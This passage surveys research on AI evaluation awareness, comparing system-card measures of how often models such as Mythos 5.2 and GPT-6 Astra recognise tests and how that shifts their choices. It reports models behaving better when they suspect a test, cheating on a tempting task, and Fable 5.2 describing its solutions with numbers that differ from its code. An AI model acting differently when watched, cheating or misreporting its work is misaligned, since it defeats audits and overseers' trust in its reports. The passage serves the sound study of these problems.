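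Later system cards differ on how much models say about being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 showed significantly more stated awareness of tests than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior. It describes Mythos 5's awareness of tests and reasoning about grading as significant and not always put into words.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2, the model with the newest figure. An investigating model with tools for reading internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

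cheema objects that the card doesn't say how the choices changed. If a model that suspects a test behaves better, the audit overstates how safe it is in real use. If it plays along with what it takes for a fiction, the audit may understate it. The 43% also can't tell us how often the model recognized a test without acting on it, because such cases score below 6.

OpenAI's published measure depends more on what the model writes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written thinking about how it will be graded or rewarded, so the measure leaves out anything the model doesn't write down. The card also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. According to Forkast, a news site, the testing group Apollo Research found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model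 was set to reason at length. This can't be compared with the similar figure for Mythos 5.2 because the tests and definitions differ too much.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that weakening the model's internal signs of test awareness made it modestly more likely to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, but changed its other behavior little. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it classifies a situation as a test. Alternatively, checking for a test may be part of how it recognizes suspicious requests, which would help it with real users too.

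A more recent experiment, in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line lowered Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, calls the results tentative, and had picked the one change to the prompt that seemed most telling. Because the models were told about the test, the results don't show what they do when they only suspect one.

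In the same experiments, Fable 5.2 at first seemed so honest that peralice thought some of the reported cheating was grader error. But Fable had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. Comparing the description with the code was enough to find this, without reading any internal states.
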